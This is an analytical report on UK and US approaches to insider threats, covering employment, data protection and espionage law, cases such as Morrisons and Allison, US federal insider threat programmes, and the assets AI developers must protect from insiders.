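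Employers cannot get round this by ordering a more thorough standard or enhanced check, because those are available only for listed kinds of work, such as jobs with children. Making applicants request their own police records and hand them over is an offence under section 184 of the Data Protection Act 2018, as the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) explains in *Computer Misuse Act*, its guidance for prosecutors.

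### Nationality

Under the Equality Act 2010, race includes nationality and national origins. If a company rejects every applicant who is a citizen of a particular foreign state because it believes that state wants its research, this is direct discrimination, and a good business reason is no defence. Rejecting British citizens because their parents came from that country is also direct discrimination.

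The company has two possible defences. Section 192 of the Act permits action that is proportionate for safeguarding national security, and private employers can rely on it. Schedule 9 permits an employer to require a particular characteristic if the job really needs it and the requirement is proportionate. Neither defence suits a blanket ban. The company would have to show that it was protecting national security, not just its profits, and a tribunal would probably ask why it could not assess each applicant individually. It would have a much stronger case for a post handling SECRET defence material than for one in marketing.

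Nationality is a hard case because some governments pressure their citizens abroad through relatives at home. An employer may act on evidence that a particular person is under such pressure, but it cannot infer this from the person's nationality. It is safer to ask every candidate for a high-risk role the same questions about work for foreign governments, funding from abroad and continuing obligations to other employers, and to restrict every new employee's access at first.

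A rule that all applicants must have lived in the UK for five years would exclude more foreign than British applicants, so it could be indirect discrimination. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as checking people's histories. A rejection would be harder to defend if the employer never considered NPSA's alternative of hiring the person with restrictions.

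The Equality Act also affects how employers respond to warning signs. Long-term depression can be a disability, so an employer that restricts someone's access because of it or behaviour resulting from it may have to justify the decision. Alcohol addiction is not a disability in itself, but an illness it causes may be.

### Monitoring staff

Data protection law allows employers to monitor staff, within limits. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. ICO (2023) published guidance on monitoring alongside research in which 70% of the public said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive.

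An employer first needs a lawful basis for using workers' personal data. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* advises that consent is not usually suitable, because workers may feel unable to refuse. A clause in the employment contract seldom provides a lawful basis either. Most employers will probably rely on "legitimate interests". For this, the employer needs a legitimate purpose, the monitoring must be necessary for it, and the worker's interests must not override the employer's.

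The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed some of these rules, and the ICO confirms that all its data protection provisions are in force. The guidance lists six lawful bases, but the Act added a seventh, "recognised legitimate interests", for certain purposes, including safeguarding national security and preventing or investigating crime. An employer using this basis does not have to weigh its interests against the worker's. The basis could suit an investigation into a suspected theft of trade secrets, but it is less convincing for monitoring a whole workforce in case someone steals, because the monitoring still has to be necessary.

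The 2025 Act also relaxed the restrictions on significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Workers can still challenge such a decision and ask for a person to review it. If 98% of an employer's alerts are wrong, as in the earlier example of 2,000 staff, it would be unwise to let software suspend anyone.

An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before high-risk monitoring, such as recording keystrokes. This is a written analysis of the risks to the people affected and how to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the ICO before starting. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* also requires an assessment for monitoring emails and messages. Email is one of the two routes that the NCSC and NPSA tell employers to prioritise, so employers who follow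 that advice must do an assessment first.

One reason is that emails contain much besides work. The ICO compares a bank that monitors its workers' transactions for fraud with one that monitors all their emails. The second bank could see messages to a union representative or occupational health staff. Information about union membership and health has extra legal protection, so that bank must satisfy a further condition as well as having a lawful basis. Monitoring intended to detect crime also needs a specific condition.

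The employer should also choose the least intrusive method that works. In another of the ICO's examples, a company finds that a few remote workers started later than they claimed, and gives managers webcam images of everyone. This probably breaks the law, because the company could have checked when people logged on instead. Good security advice also supports using less intrusive methods. For example, blocking unapproved USB sticks collects much less information about people than recording everything they copy.

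Employers may not keep monitoring data just in case it becomes useful. An employer could probably justify keeping activity logs for four months by citing NPSA's recommended review of departing staff, but would struggle to justify ten years. A written policy also does not justify monitoring if the employer departs from it in practice. ICO gives the example of an employer that cannot rely on its ban on personal calls because it tolerates a few.

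Covert monitoring is lawful only in exceptional circumstances. The ICO expects senior managers to authorise it. They should have grounds to suspect a crime or gross misconduct, and to think that warning workers would prejudice the investigation. The employer must complete an impact assessment. It should keep the monitoring as short as possible, stop when the investigation ends, and not normally monitor personal emails.

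These conditions apply if the employer secretly carries out the extra monitoring that NPSA suggests before and after a suspect's interview. Evidence that someone copied the customer database the day after accepting a job with a rival might satisfy them, but a manager's feeling that the person has become withdrawn would not. The suspect can later request the monitoring data, and the employer may have to hand it over.

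### Dismissal, and the engineer who goes to the press

An employer can fairly dismiss someone for misconduct without proving a crime if it genuinely believed the person was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief and had investigated reasonably. The dismissal can be fair even if the employer's belief later turns out to be wrong. Employees normally need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, but this requirement will fall to six months on 1 January 2027. Claims about discrimination or whistleblowing need no minimum service.

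Suppose an engineer at a company that makes train brakes finds internal safety test results showing that the brakes sometimes failed, and gives copies to a journalist. NPSA classes this as an unauthorised disclosure, but the Employment Rights Act 1996 may protect the engineer.

The engineer must reasonably believe that disclosing the information is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, danger to someone's health or safety, and attempts to conceal any of these. Failing brakes clearly qualify as a danger to safety, and the engineer can be wrong about the brakes as long as the belief was reasonable.

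That is enough to protect a report to the employer. A report to an official regulator on the government's list has to meet slightly stricter conditions, and a disclosure to a journalist has to meet four more:

1. The engineer reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.
2. The engineer is not acting for personal gain, so selling the story would end the protection.
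3. The engineer has already told the employer or a listed regulator much the same thing, or reasonably expects the employer to retaliate for such a report. If no listed regulator covers the problem, a reasonable belief that the employer would hide or destroy the evidence is also enough.
4. Going to the journalist is reasonable in all the circumstances, including how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing and what the employer did about any earlier report.

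If the failure is exceptionally serious, the third condition falls away but the others remain.

An engineer who reported the failures in March, heard nothing by June and then gave the journalist three test reports would have a good chance of protection. An engineer who went straight to the journalist with the whole project folder, including customer contracts and colleagues' home addresses, would probably fail the fourth condition and might fail the third.

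A disclosure also loses protection if making it is a crime. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for civil servants and government contractors to disclose certain kinds of information, and it has no public interest defence. An engineer working on a defence contract could therefore be in a much weaker position than one working on trains. The whistleblowing scheme does not cover staff of the intelligence agencies or members of the armed forces.

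The law protects the disclosure but not necessarily the way the engineer got the documents. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure, then told the school. He lost because the Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not for the warning. An engineer who used a colleague's password to get the test reports could lose for the same reason.

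If the disclosure is protected, the company cannot enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent it, and dismissing the engineer for it is automatically unfair. Compensation is uncapped. An employer that discovers a leak to the press should therefore check whether these conditions apply before starting disciplinary proceedings.

The law is harder to apply to harms that may never happen. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told AI developers to "listen when your scientists warn of serious dangers", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but this gave the scientists no new rights. The 1996 Act covers information that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about breaches of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. A scientist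 who thinks a system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster might seem to fail that test. Their best argument is that this risk already endangers people, just as faulty brakes endanger passengers before any crash.

### When an employee goes beyond their access

Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to gain access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. This clearly covers a hacker, but it applies less clearly to employees because they have permission to use at least part of the system.

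The leading case on employees began at American Express in Florida. A credit analyst was assigned certain customers' accounts but could open others. She did so and passed on information that her accomplices used to forge credit cards and obtain large sums. The United States asked Britain to extradite an alleged accomplice, Allison. A magistrate rejected two of the three charges because an earlier case, *DPP v Bignell*, suggested that someone entitled to use that kind of data did not commit the offence.

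In August 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed. It ruled that the offence depends on authority to access the actual data involved, so permission to open one account does not extend to another of the same kind (*RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison*, law report, SCL, 1999).

The Lords still accepted the result in *Bignell*. Two police officers had asked a computer operator to look up information on the police national computer for private purposes. The operator did not know the purposes were private and had authority to answer requests that officers made in the proper form, so nobody had gained unauthorised access.

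*Allison* gives employers a practical reason to put in writing what staff may access. According to the CPS, an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of their authority, so prosecutors look at the employment contract, spoken advice and normal practice in the office. If everyone in a call centre browses customers' files out of boredom and no manager objects, a prosecution will be difficult. A written rule that staff may open only the files of customers they are dealing with makes prosecution easier and probably deters some browsing.

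The offence does not cover reading or photographing a colleague's screen, because the person has not made a computer do anything. Someone who copies files they are entitled to open is harder to convict, since the defence can argue that the access was authorised and only the later use was not. Prosecutors may instead turn to fraud or, for personal data, to section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Section 170 makes it an offence, punishable only by a fine, to obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it.

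Sabotage carries much heavier penalties. An employee who knowingly does something unauthorised to a computer can be imprisoned for up to ten years if they intend to impair it or are reckless about doing so. The maximum is 14 years if the act causes serious damage to the environment, as Vitek Boden's interference with the sewage controls in Queensland did.

### Helping a foreign state

The National Security Act 2023 repealed the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939. According to the Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023), the Act also created three espionage offences. The table compares them with the computer offences.

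| Offence | Main things the prosecution must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | The person knew they had no authority to access the data | 2 years |
| Unauthorised access with further intent | They also meant to commit or assist a more serious crime, such as theft | 5 years |
| Impairing a computer | They knew the act was unauthorised, and intended the impairment or were reckless about it | 10 years |
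| Unauthorised acts causing or risking serious damage | They intended serious damage, for example to the economy or environment, or were reckless about it | 14 years, or life for some of the gravest cases |
| Obtaining or disclosing protected information | Their purpose was one they knew, or should have known, was prejudicial to the UK, and there was a link to a foreign power | Life |
| Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets | They knew, or should have known, that they had no authorisation, and there was a link to a foreign power | 14 years |
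| Assisting a foreign intelligence service | They intended to give material help with its UK-related activities, or knew or should have known that this was likely | 14 years |

David Smith, the embassy guard in Berlin, received 13 years and 2 months under the 1911 Act. Someone who did the same today could face a life sentence.

Protected information is anything to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be, to protect the UK's safety or interests. It need not belong to the government, so a private water company's plans for guarding its reservoirs could qualify. A trade secret must have commercial value that would suffer if experts in the field learned it, and must be something its owner could reasonably be expected to protect. The owner need not have protected it, so a start-up with careless security is still covered.

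These two offences differ from ordinary theft by an employee because they require a link to a foreign power. Under section 31 of the National Security Act 2023, the person must either act for or on behalf of a foreign power, and know or have reason to know it, or intend to benefit one. If a researcher copies a drug formula before moving to a British competitor, there is normally no such link. Moving to a private foreign company does not create one by itself either. The link does exist if that company is acting for a foreign ministry and the researcher ought to have realised it, even if the money came through several other companies. It also exists if the researcher copied the formula to help a foreign government without being recruited.

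The offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service has no separate foreign power condition, so prosecutors might argue that someone who leaked documents to the press should have known that publication would help a hostile service. They would still have to show that material help was likely, which would be hard with reports on train brakes but easier with a list of intelligence officers.

The University of Cambridge's *National Security Act 2023* warns researchers that the Act may affect their work with partners abroad. It describes the Act as applying to UK nationals and residents, which is too narrow, because a visiting foreign scientist who copies a trade secret in a British laboratory for a foreign state can also commit an offence under it. Nationality and residence matter mainly when all the conduct takes place overseas.

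Parliament extended the regime in July 2026 with the National Security (State Threats) Act. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the Act lets the Home Secretary designate bodies involved in threats from foreign powers, and makes it an offence to support or assist them or to obtain a material benefit from them. The government wanted to reach states that act through proxies such as criminal gangs. According to UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), some of the offences treat a designated body much like a foreign intelligence service. An employee who sells a staff list to a designated gang could therefore be guilty even if prosecutors do not link the gang to a particular spy agency.

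Under the 2023 Act, a person can be prosecuted for preparing to disclose protected information even if they have not disclosed any. In October 2026 prosecutors brought this charge and another under the Act against Teddy Young, a Royal Navy sailor with high-level clearance. Associated Press' *Royal Navy sailor appears in court on charges of spying for Russia* (2026) reports the allegation that he kept sensitive defence and intelligence material during his first deployment, drafted a message and used the dark web to try to contact the Russian authorities. These are only allegations, and the court did not ask him for a plea at his first hearing.

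The police had first arrested Young in May 2025, more than 16 months before they charged him. The navy removed him from his duties and suspended his clearance straight away. An employer in that position has to decide whether to restrict someone's access long before a jury reaches a verdict.

### Who pays for the leak? The Morrisons case

People whose information an insider leaked may sue the employer, because a conviction does not compensate them. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, leaked the details of nearly 100,000 staff. He was a "super user" with access to salaries, bank details and home addresses, according to *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* by the barristers' chambers 12KBW. In November 2013 he copied payroll data that he needed for his work, and later put it on a file-sharing website and sent it to newspapers. He had a grudge against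 the company over an earlier incident and received eight years in prison, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court rules on vicarious liability for data breach*.

Thousands of Skelton's colleagues sued Morrisons. They relied mainly on vicarious liability, the rule that an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their employment, even if the employer was not at fault. The High Court and the Court of Appeal both held Morrisons vicariously liable. They reasoned that Skelton had received the data as part of his job, and they treated the leak as the end of an unbroken chain of events.

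On 1 April 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants [2020] UKSC 12* (2020) gives as the first reason that publishing the data online was not part of Skelton's "field of activities", because Morrisons had not authorised him to do it. The fact that his job gave him the opportunity was not enough to make Morrisons liable. His motive also mattered, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not trying, however badly, to do his employer's work.

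The judgment gives employers limited protection, because the court also held that data protection law does not rule out vicarious liability. A payroll clerk who emails the same file to the wrong address while doing the job could still make the employer liable. Thakerar (2020), a lawyer writing the day after the judgment, stressed that employers without a vindictive employee to blame will most likely face the consequences. This exception is considerable because accidents are apparently the more common kind of insider event.

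Employers also have their own legal duty to keep personal data secure. The trial judge found that Morrisons had fallen short in one respect, by having no organised system for deleting such data, but that this had not caused the leak. The NCSC and NPSA later used the case as an example of missing controls on copying and exporting data. An employer can therefore avoid liability in court even when the government's advisers consider its security inadequate.

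## How do the UK and US approaches differ?

Both the UK and the US give private companies advice about insiders. The best-known compulsory US rules apply to federal agencies and to companies with classified contracts. The British government also has compulsory rules for its own departments, through BPSS and national security vetting. A fair comparison therefore compares the two governments' rules for their own staff, and NPSA's advice with the American advice for private employers.

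### Three American definitions

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks an archive of classified material. The order required every agency that uses classified computer networks to start an insider threat programme, and set up a National Insider Threat Task Force to write the standards. The National Insider Threat Policy of November 2012, which appears in the Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), added the definition of an insider that the order lacked: "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource". It defines an insider threat as the threat that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States.

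The US policy applies to fewer people than the definition of an insider covers. It applies to people with access to classified information, including soldiers, consultants and contractors, but not to the president or vice president. A cleaner with a pass to a federal building but no clearance is therefore an insider whom the programme need not cover.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises companies and local governments. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. An insider threat is the potential for an insider to use that access or understanding to harm the organisation, whether through malice, complacency or accident. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) narrows "understanding" to "special understanding", which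 usefully excludes, for example, a shopper who only knows where the doors are.

The CERT Division, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, used to include intent in its definition of an insider. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2006) defined insiders as current or former employees or contractors who "intentionally exceeded or misused" their access to computer systems or data. According to the software company BMC, the definition changed in March 2017. Since then, CERT has defined insider threat as the potential for someone with current or past authorised access to use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation (Carnegie Mellon University, *Insider Threat or Insider Risk*, 2020).

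| | National Insider Threat Policy (2012) | CISA (restated 2024) | CERT (2017) | NPSA (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | People with access to US Government resources | People with access to, or knowledge of, any organisation's resources | People with access to any organisation's assets | People with access to, or knowledge of, any organisation's resources |
| What is an insider threat? | A possibility | A possibility | A possibility | A person or group |
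| Does a threat need intent? | No | No | No | No, but without intent, harm must be likely |
| Do former staff count? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is knowledge enough without access? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it include violence? | Yes, if it harms US security | Yes, including threats and bullying | Yes, if it harms the organisation | Yes |
| Whose interests are harmed? | The nation's | The organisation's | The organisation's | The organisation's |
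| Does it bind anyone? | Yes, federal agencies with access to classified information | No | No | No |

The different meanings of "insider threat" will probably cause the most trouble in practice. In the American definitions, it is something that might happen, which is close to what NPSA calls insider risk. The US Commerce Department even defines "insider risk" in almost the same words that the 2012 policy uses for "insider threat". If an American parent company tells its British subsidiary that it has found twelve insider threats, it may mean twelve ways of losing data, but the subsidiary may think it means twelve people.

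CISA also defines violence very broadly, to include harassment, bullying and offensive jokes as well as terrorism and physical attacks. A manager should deal with offensive jokes, but handling complaints about them in the same system as espionage could make colleagues reluctant to complain.

### A negligent engineer and a former electrician

Suppose an engineer takes confidential drawings home on a memory stick, knowing that the company forbids it, and leaves the stick on a train. CISA would call this negligence, and one of its examples is losing a storage device that holds sensitive information. CERT's wording fits less neatly, because the engineer broke the rule on purpose and only the loss was unintentional. However, CERT changed its definition to include people who act without malice. Under NPSA's definitions, the engineer is an insider and the loss is an insider event, but the engineer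 is an insider threat only if more harm is likely.

The 2012 policy, by contrast, covers the lost stick only if the engineer had access to a US Government resource and the loss could harm US security. Drawings of a fighter jet would probably meet that test, but drawings of a wind turbine for a private customer would not.

None of these four definitions depends on whether the engineer broke a rule. The definition from INSA (2015), an American association for the intelligence industry, did, because it covered witting or unwitting acts "in contravention of law or policy". CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). If the exception permitted the upload, INSA's definition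 would not cover it, even though the documents could still have leaked. NPSA's and CISA's definitions can cover it because they depend on harm.

The definitions disagree about an electrician who finished a contract at a data centre two years ago, handed back the pass, and now tells thieves which alarm does not work. CISA's and NPSA's definitions both clearly cover the electrician, who once had access and still has the knowledge. CERT's definition includes people who used to have access, but the threat has to come from using that access. Read literally, it excludes the electrician, who is using only memory. The 2012 policy excludes the electrician for two reasons, because the electrician has no access now and does not use any.

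A login that nobody had cancelled would change two of the answers. CERT's definition would clearly apply, and the 2012 policy might apply, depending on whether the login still counts as "authorized".

*Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016), the National Insider Threat Task Force's guide for private organisations, still defines an insider as a person "with" access. Yet it also warns that an insider can do as much damage in the 30 to 90 days after leaving as before. The task force seems to have noticed that its wording leaves out people who have left, without fixing it.

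The 2012 definition concerns harm to the security of the United States, while the 2016 guide concerns harm to the interests of the insider's own organisation. The guide's main case study shows why this change matters to companies. An employee of American Superconductor, based in Austria, gave the company's wind turbine software to a Chinese customer, Sinovel, and received $20,000. The company's market value fell from more than $1 billion at the start of 2011 to about $87 million in late 2015, and its workforce shrank from over 900 to about 250. Sinovel had accounted for over 70% of the company's revenue, so much of the damage came from losing its main customer. The 2012 definition would probably not have covered this theft, because nothing in the account suggests that the employee had access to a US Government resource.

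### What federal agencies have to do

The US minimum standards of November 2012 bind the executive branch. Each agency head must appoint a senior official to run the agency's insider threat programme and report on it every year. The agency must be able to monitor what users do on all its classified networks. It must train staff with clearances within 30 days of their arrival and annually after that, and consult lawyers and civil liberties officials about how the programme works.

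The US approach centres on a team that combines records from across an agency. The National Insider Threat Task Force says this team should be able to see records including personnel security files, polygraph reports, foreign travel, financial disclosures, print logs, payroll files and disciplinary files. This addresses the complaint of Kennedy's British practitioners that human resources, audit and security keep information from one another. But it also lets a small group see a great deal of private information, so the standards limit access to staff who need the records for their work and provide for oversight reviews.

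Screening plays a much smaller part in the US federal insider threat programme than in NPSA's guidance. The US programme mainly detects trouble among people who already have access. A separate order from 1995 governs who may see classified information, so those running the programme can assume that the government has already investigated the people they monitor. NPSA cannot assume this, so its guidance starts with the job and the applicant.

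Making insider threat programmes compulsory has not brought quick results in the US. Agencies had 180 days to set up a programme, but in 2018, nearly six years later, the National Insider Threat Task Force acknowledged in its answers to frequently asked questions that many were still working towards full compliance with the minimum standards. Its *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) reported "considerable progress" by September 2024, though that is the judgement of the body in charge. There is also some flexibility, because the protection needed varies across more than 80 agencies, depending on things such as how many cleared staff and how much classified information each has, according to a task force fact sheet.

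The 180 days ended in May 2013, the month Edward Snowden left for Hong Kong with documents from the National Security Agency (NSA). The programmes had barely begun, so his case is not a fair test of them. It was still embarrassing, because the order had made the NSA's director jointly responsible for technical safeguards on classified networks.

Reality Winner's leak in 2017 is a slightly better test. Monitoring did not prevent the leak, but it helped investigators find her within days, because records showed that only six people had printed the report she leaked. One case cannot show how many other people the monitoring deterred.

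### CISA's advice to private employers

CISA published the first revision of its 2020 *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026. Any organisation can use the guide, however developed its security, according to *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* (Mascellino, 2026). The new material covers remote work, AI, access control, visitor screening and hostile departures.

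*CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (Security Today, 2026) reports that when people lose their jobs involuntarily, CISA advises employers to coordinate with IT and security staff, remove access according to the risk, recover equipment and allow no unescorted visits afterwards. NPSA's exit guidance applies to a slower process, because a British employee may work for three more months after resigning, while American employers can usually dismiss people without notice or a stated reason.

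CISA also cites research that puts the average annual cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million in 2024, up from $16.2 million in 2023. That average might be useful to a large bank, but it is almost no use to a company with forty staff. NPSA's cost estimation tool instead starts from the company's own turnover and size.

Accounts of the guide's AI section conflict. Security Today reports a warning that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. Mascellino and SecureWorld describe the new material as covering only AI that outsiders use to manipulate or deceive people, such as deepfakes. Security Today's account is a little more convincing because it gives more detail. SecureWorld also criticises the guide for leaving out AI agents and machine accounts, and quotes Rex Booth, SailPoint's head of information security, who would count both as insiders.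 NPSA's definition of an insider also leaves them out.

In January 2026 CISA issued separate guidance on the team that handles insider cases. The law firm Covington's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) sets out its four phases:

- Plan: decide the team's purpose, the assets that matter most and how much risk the organisation will accept.
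- Organise: raise awareness, encourage reporting and support departments that spot a problem.
- Execute: run compulsory training and bring information together for analysis.
- Maintain: keep training, revise procedures and ask employees for feedback.

CISA suggests a team of analysts, lawyers, and staff from human resources, information security, physical security and operations. The team may also include outside members, such as police, investigators and mental health professionals. NPSA's working group includes more departments, but CISA's team also assesses particular people.

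The American team resembles the threat assessment teams that try to prevent violence in schools. Covington notes that several states have passed or amended laws since 2020 requiring educational institutions to have such teams. This background may help explain why CISA gives violence so much attention. British employers could borrow the idea of having a psychologist on call, since a manager and a security officer are poorly placed to judge whether a distressed employee is dangerous. The employers would need to agree beforehand what the psychologist may disclose.

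CISA's January guidance gives little help to an employer starting from nothing. HSToday's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Organizations to Take Action Against Insider Threats* (2026) describes it as an infographic. NPSA's role-based risk assessment, which includes a worked example of a manufacturer, gives a beginner much more to act on.

### Maturity elements and maturity levels

American agencies and British companies both use the word "maturity", but their models work differently. The task force's 2018 Maturity Framework groups 19 elements, each a capability of an advanced programme, into seven topic areas. It has no levels. Agencies choose the elements that suit them, with no deadline or formal assessment for adopting them, but must still meet the minimum standards.

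NPSA's model has no compulsory minimum, but rates an organisation from 0 to 5 on each of seven elements. The American framework also has seven headings, but this is a coincidence. NPSA's elements include pre-employment screening, while the American topics include the insider threat programme's staff and their access to information.

The task force considered tougher standards for everyone but rejected them as a "one-size-fits-some solution". That is reasonable when the agencies range from the Pentagon to tiny commissions, but it lets an agency choose the elements it finds easiest, which is harder to hide under NPSA's levels.

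CISA's self-assessment is a closer match for NPSA's free online tool. CISA developed the self-assessment with Carnegie Mellon and released it in 2021 as a form that produces a report. It is mainly for small and medium-sized organisations that may have no security department.

Neither country has shown that a higher rating means fewer insider events. In 2018 the US National Insider Threat Task Force promised that its assessments of agencies would include "measures of effectiveness". Before then, it had apparently checked mainly whether agencies met the requirements.

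### Three thousand cases against 120

American research draws on far more cases than British research. CERT began in 2001 with a study sponsored by the US Secret Service, and has since collected over 3,000 insider incidents and produced more than 150 publications, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. An earlier edition, the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition*, drew on more than 1,500 cases. The total grew because researchers found more cases, which does not mean that insider crime doubled. In the UK, CPNI's 2013 study covered about 120 cases, and only summaries of it are public.

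More cases make percentages more precise. If half the cases in a random sample of 120 involved a grievance, the true share could plausibly lie between 41% and 59%. With 3,000 cases, the range would be 48% to 52%. But neither collection is a random sample, and adding cases would not account for insiders who were never caught or provide the missing comparison with people who did no harm.

The *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, the consultancy Istari's summary of CERT's 2022 findings, describes finance, insurance and public administration as the sectors most prone to insider attacks, and property, construction and agriculture as the least prone. This ranking does not account for differences in how likely each sector is to detect an attack. A farm may never discover that someone has been selling its diesel, whereas banks monitor their staff closely and keep detailed records of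 who moved money.

Istari also reports that dismissal and resignation were the most common stressors before an incident, and that data most often left by email, removable media or paper. The finding about how data left is more useful because an employer can act on it without predicting who will offend. It also supports the British advice to deal with email and external storage first, though employers need to consider printing too.

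CERT's early study and CPNI's study both counted only deliberate acts, but CERT's study concentrated on computer systems and data, while CPNI's included misuse of any of an employer's assets. The two studies would therefore give different percentages for fraud or sabotage even if insiders in both countries behaved identically.

The US defence department has taken a more psychological approach. Its personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, studied ten cases in depth, tracing how each person moved from disgruntlement to an attack. According to Carnegie Mellon's 2006 slides, the work was done by Eric Shaw, whose critical pathway NPSA now teaches, and the findings were similar to CERT's. Ten cases are too few for percentages, but they can show the order of events, which a database of 3,000 brief entries may not. PERSEREC has also compiled the cases of more than 200 Americans who have spied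 since 1947, enough to compare generations of spies, and the UK has published nothing comparable.

### Common ground, and differences in law

When NPSA changed its definitions in 2023, it cited recent changes by CERT and the US government, although CERT had made its change six years earlier. CISA's definition of an insider is so similar to NPSA's that one very likely influenced the other. Both even leave it unclear whether "authorised" applies to knowledge as well as access.

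NPSA went further than CISA by defining risk, threat and event separately, and some American bodies have moved in the same direction. For example, CERT's guide used to be about "mitigating insider threats" and is now about "managing insider risk". But the UK and US still use "threat" to mean different things.

Much of the UK and US practical advice was similar before 2023. The US task force's 2016 guide told private employers to identify their most valuable assets, check applicants' references and education, repeat checks later and use a checklist when people leave. It suggested reviewing a leaver's network activity for a period such as the 30 days before departure. NPSA also uses 30 days, but counts back from when the employer learned that the person was leaving. NPSA's version is better for long notice periods, because the American review would cover only the last month of a three-month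 notice period.

The National Insider Threat Task Force also suggests contacting former employees a week or two after they leave to ask how they are. This costs almost nothing, and British employers could easily do the same.

The US approach to monitoring is harder to copy. Every cleared federal employee signs an agreement accepting that their activity on any agency network may be monitored and used as evidence against them. A British employer could use the same form to tell staff about monitoring, but could seldom rely on their signatures as the legal basis for it. The task force warns private employers that privacy laws differ between countries and between American states.

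In the US, CISA covers both cyber security and physical infrastructure, while the UK splits these between the NCSC and NPSA. CISA, unlike NPSA, is subject to freedom of information law. The US has also published its order, policy and minimum standards in full, so anyone can compare what agencies do with what they are supposed to do.

The 2011 US order forbids insider threat programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, a rule worth copying whatever the local law. The order also names the act that covers intelligence staff, whom the British whistleblowing scheme leaves out. NPSA's category of unauthorised disclosure has no exception for protected disclosures, but a UK employer can write one into its own policy. The people who monitor staff would then know, before an alert arrives, that a report to a regulator should not be investigated as a leak.

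## What can an AI developer in the UK take from this model?

An AI developer can use most of NPSA's system unchanged, because neglected grievances and forgotten accounts cause as much trouble in a laboratory as in a factory. Protecting the laboratory's most valuable assets is harder, because they are files and ideas that someone can copy without removing the original. Many of the people who need access to them come from abroad, and any of these people could soon be working for a competitor.

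### Who the developers are and what they hold

The largest British developer is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and belongs to the American company Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic run London offices from San Francisco. There are also smaller British firms, such as Wayve, which makes software for self-driving cars, and Synthesia, which makes tools for generating video. Between them they hold five kinds of asset that an insider could harm:

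- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them, and has enough computers, can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- Training methods are the techniques and know-how that make a model better or cheaper to build.
- Unreleased models may have abilities that outsiders do not know about. An insider can misuse one without copying it.
- User data includes private conversations, some about health or work.
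- Safety test results may show how to get dangerous help from a model. They may also show faults that the public has an interest in knowing about, so the law may protect a researcher who reports them.

Training methods are easy to underrate because they don't look like an asset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a secret method that halves the computing power needed for training puts its owner about eight months ahead, and a researcher could explain it to a friend in one conversation.

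### Two cases in American courts

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own Chinese company and told investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

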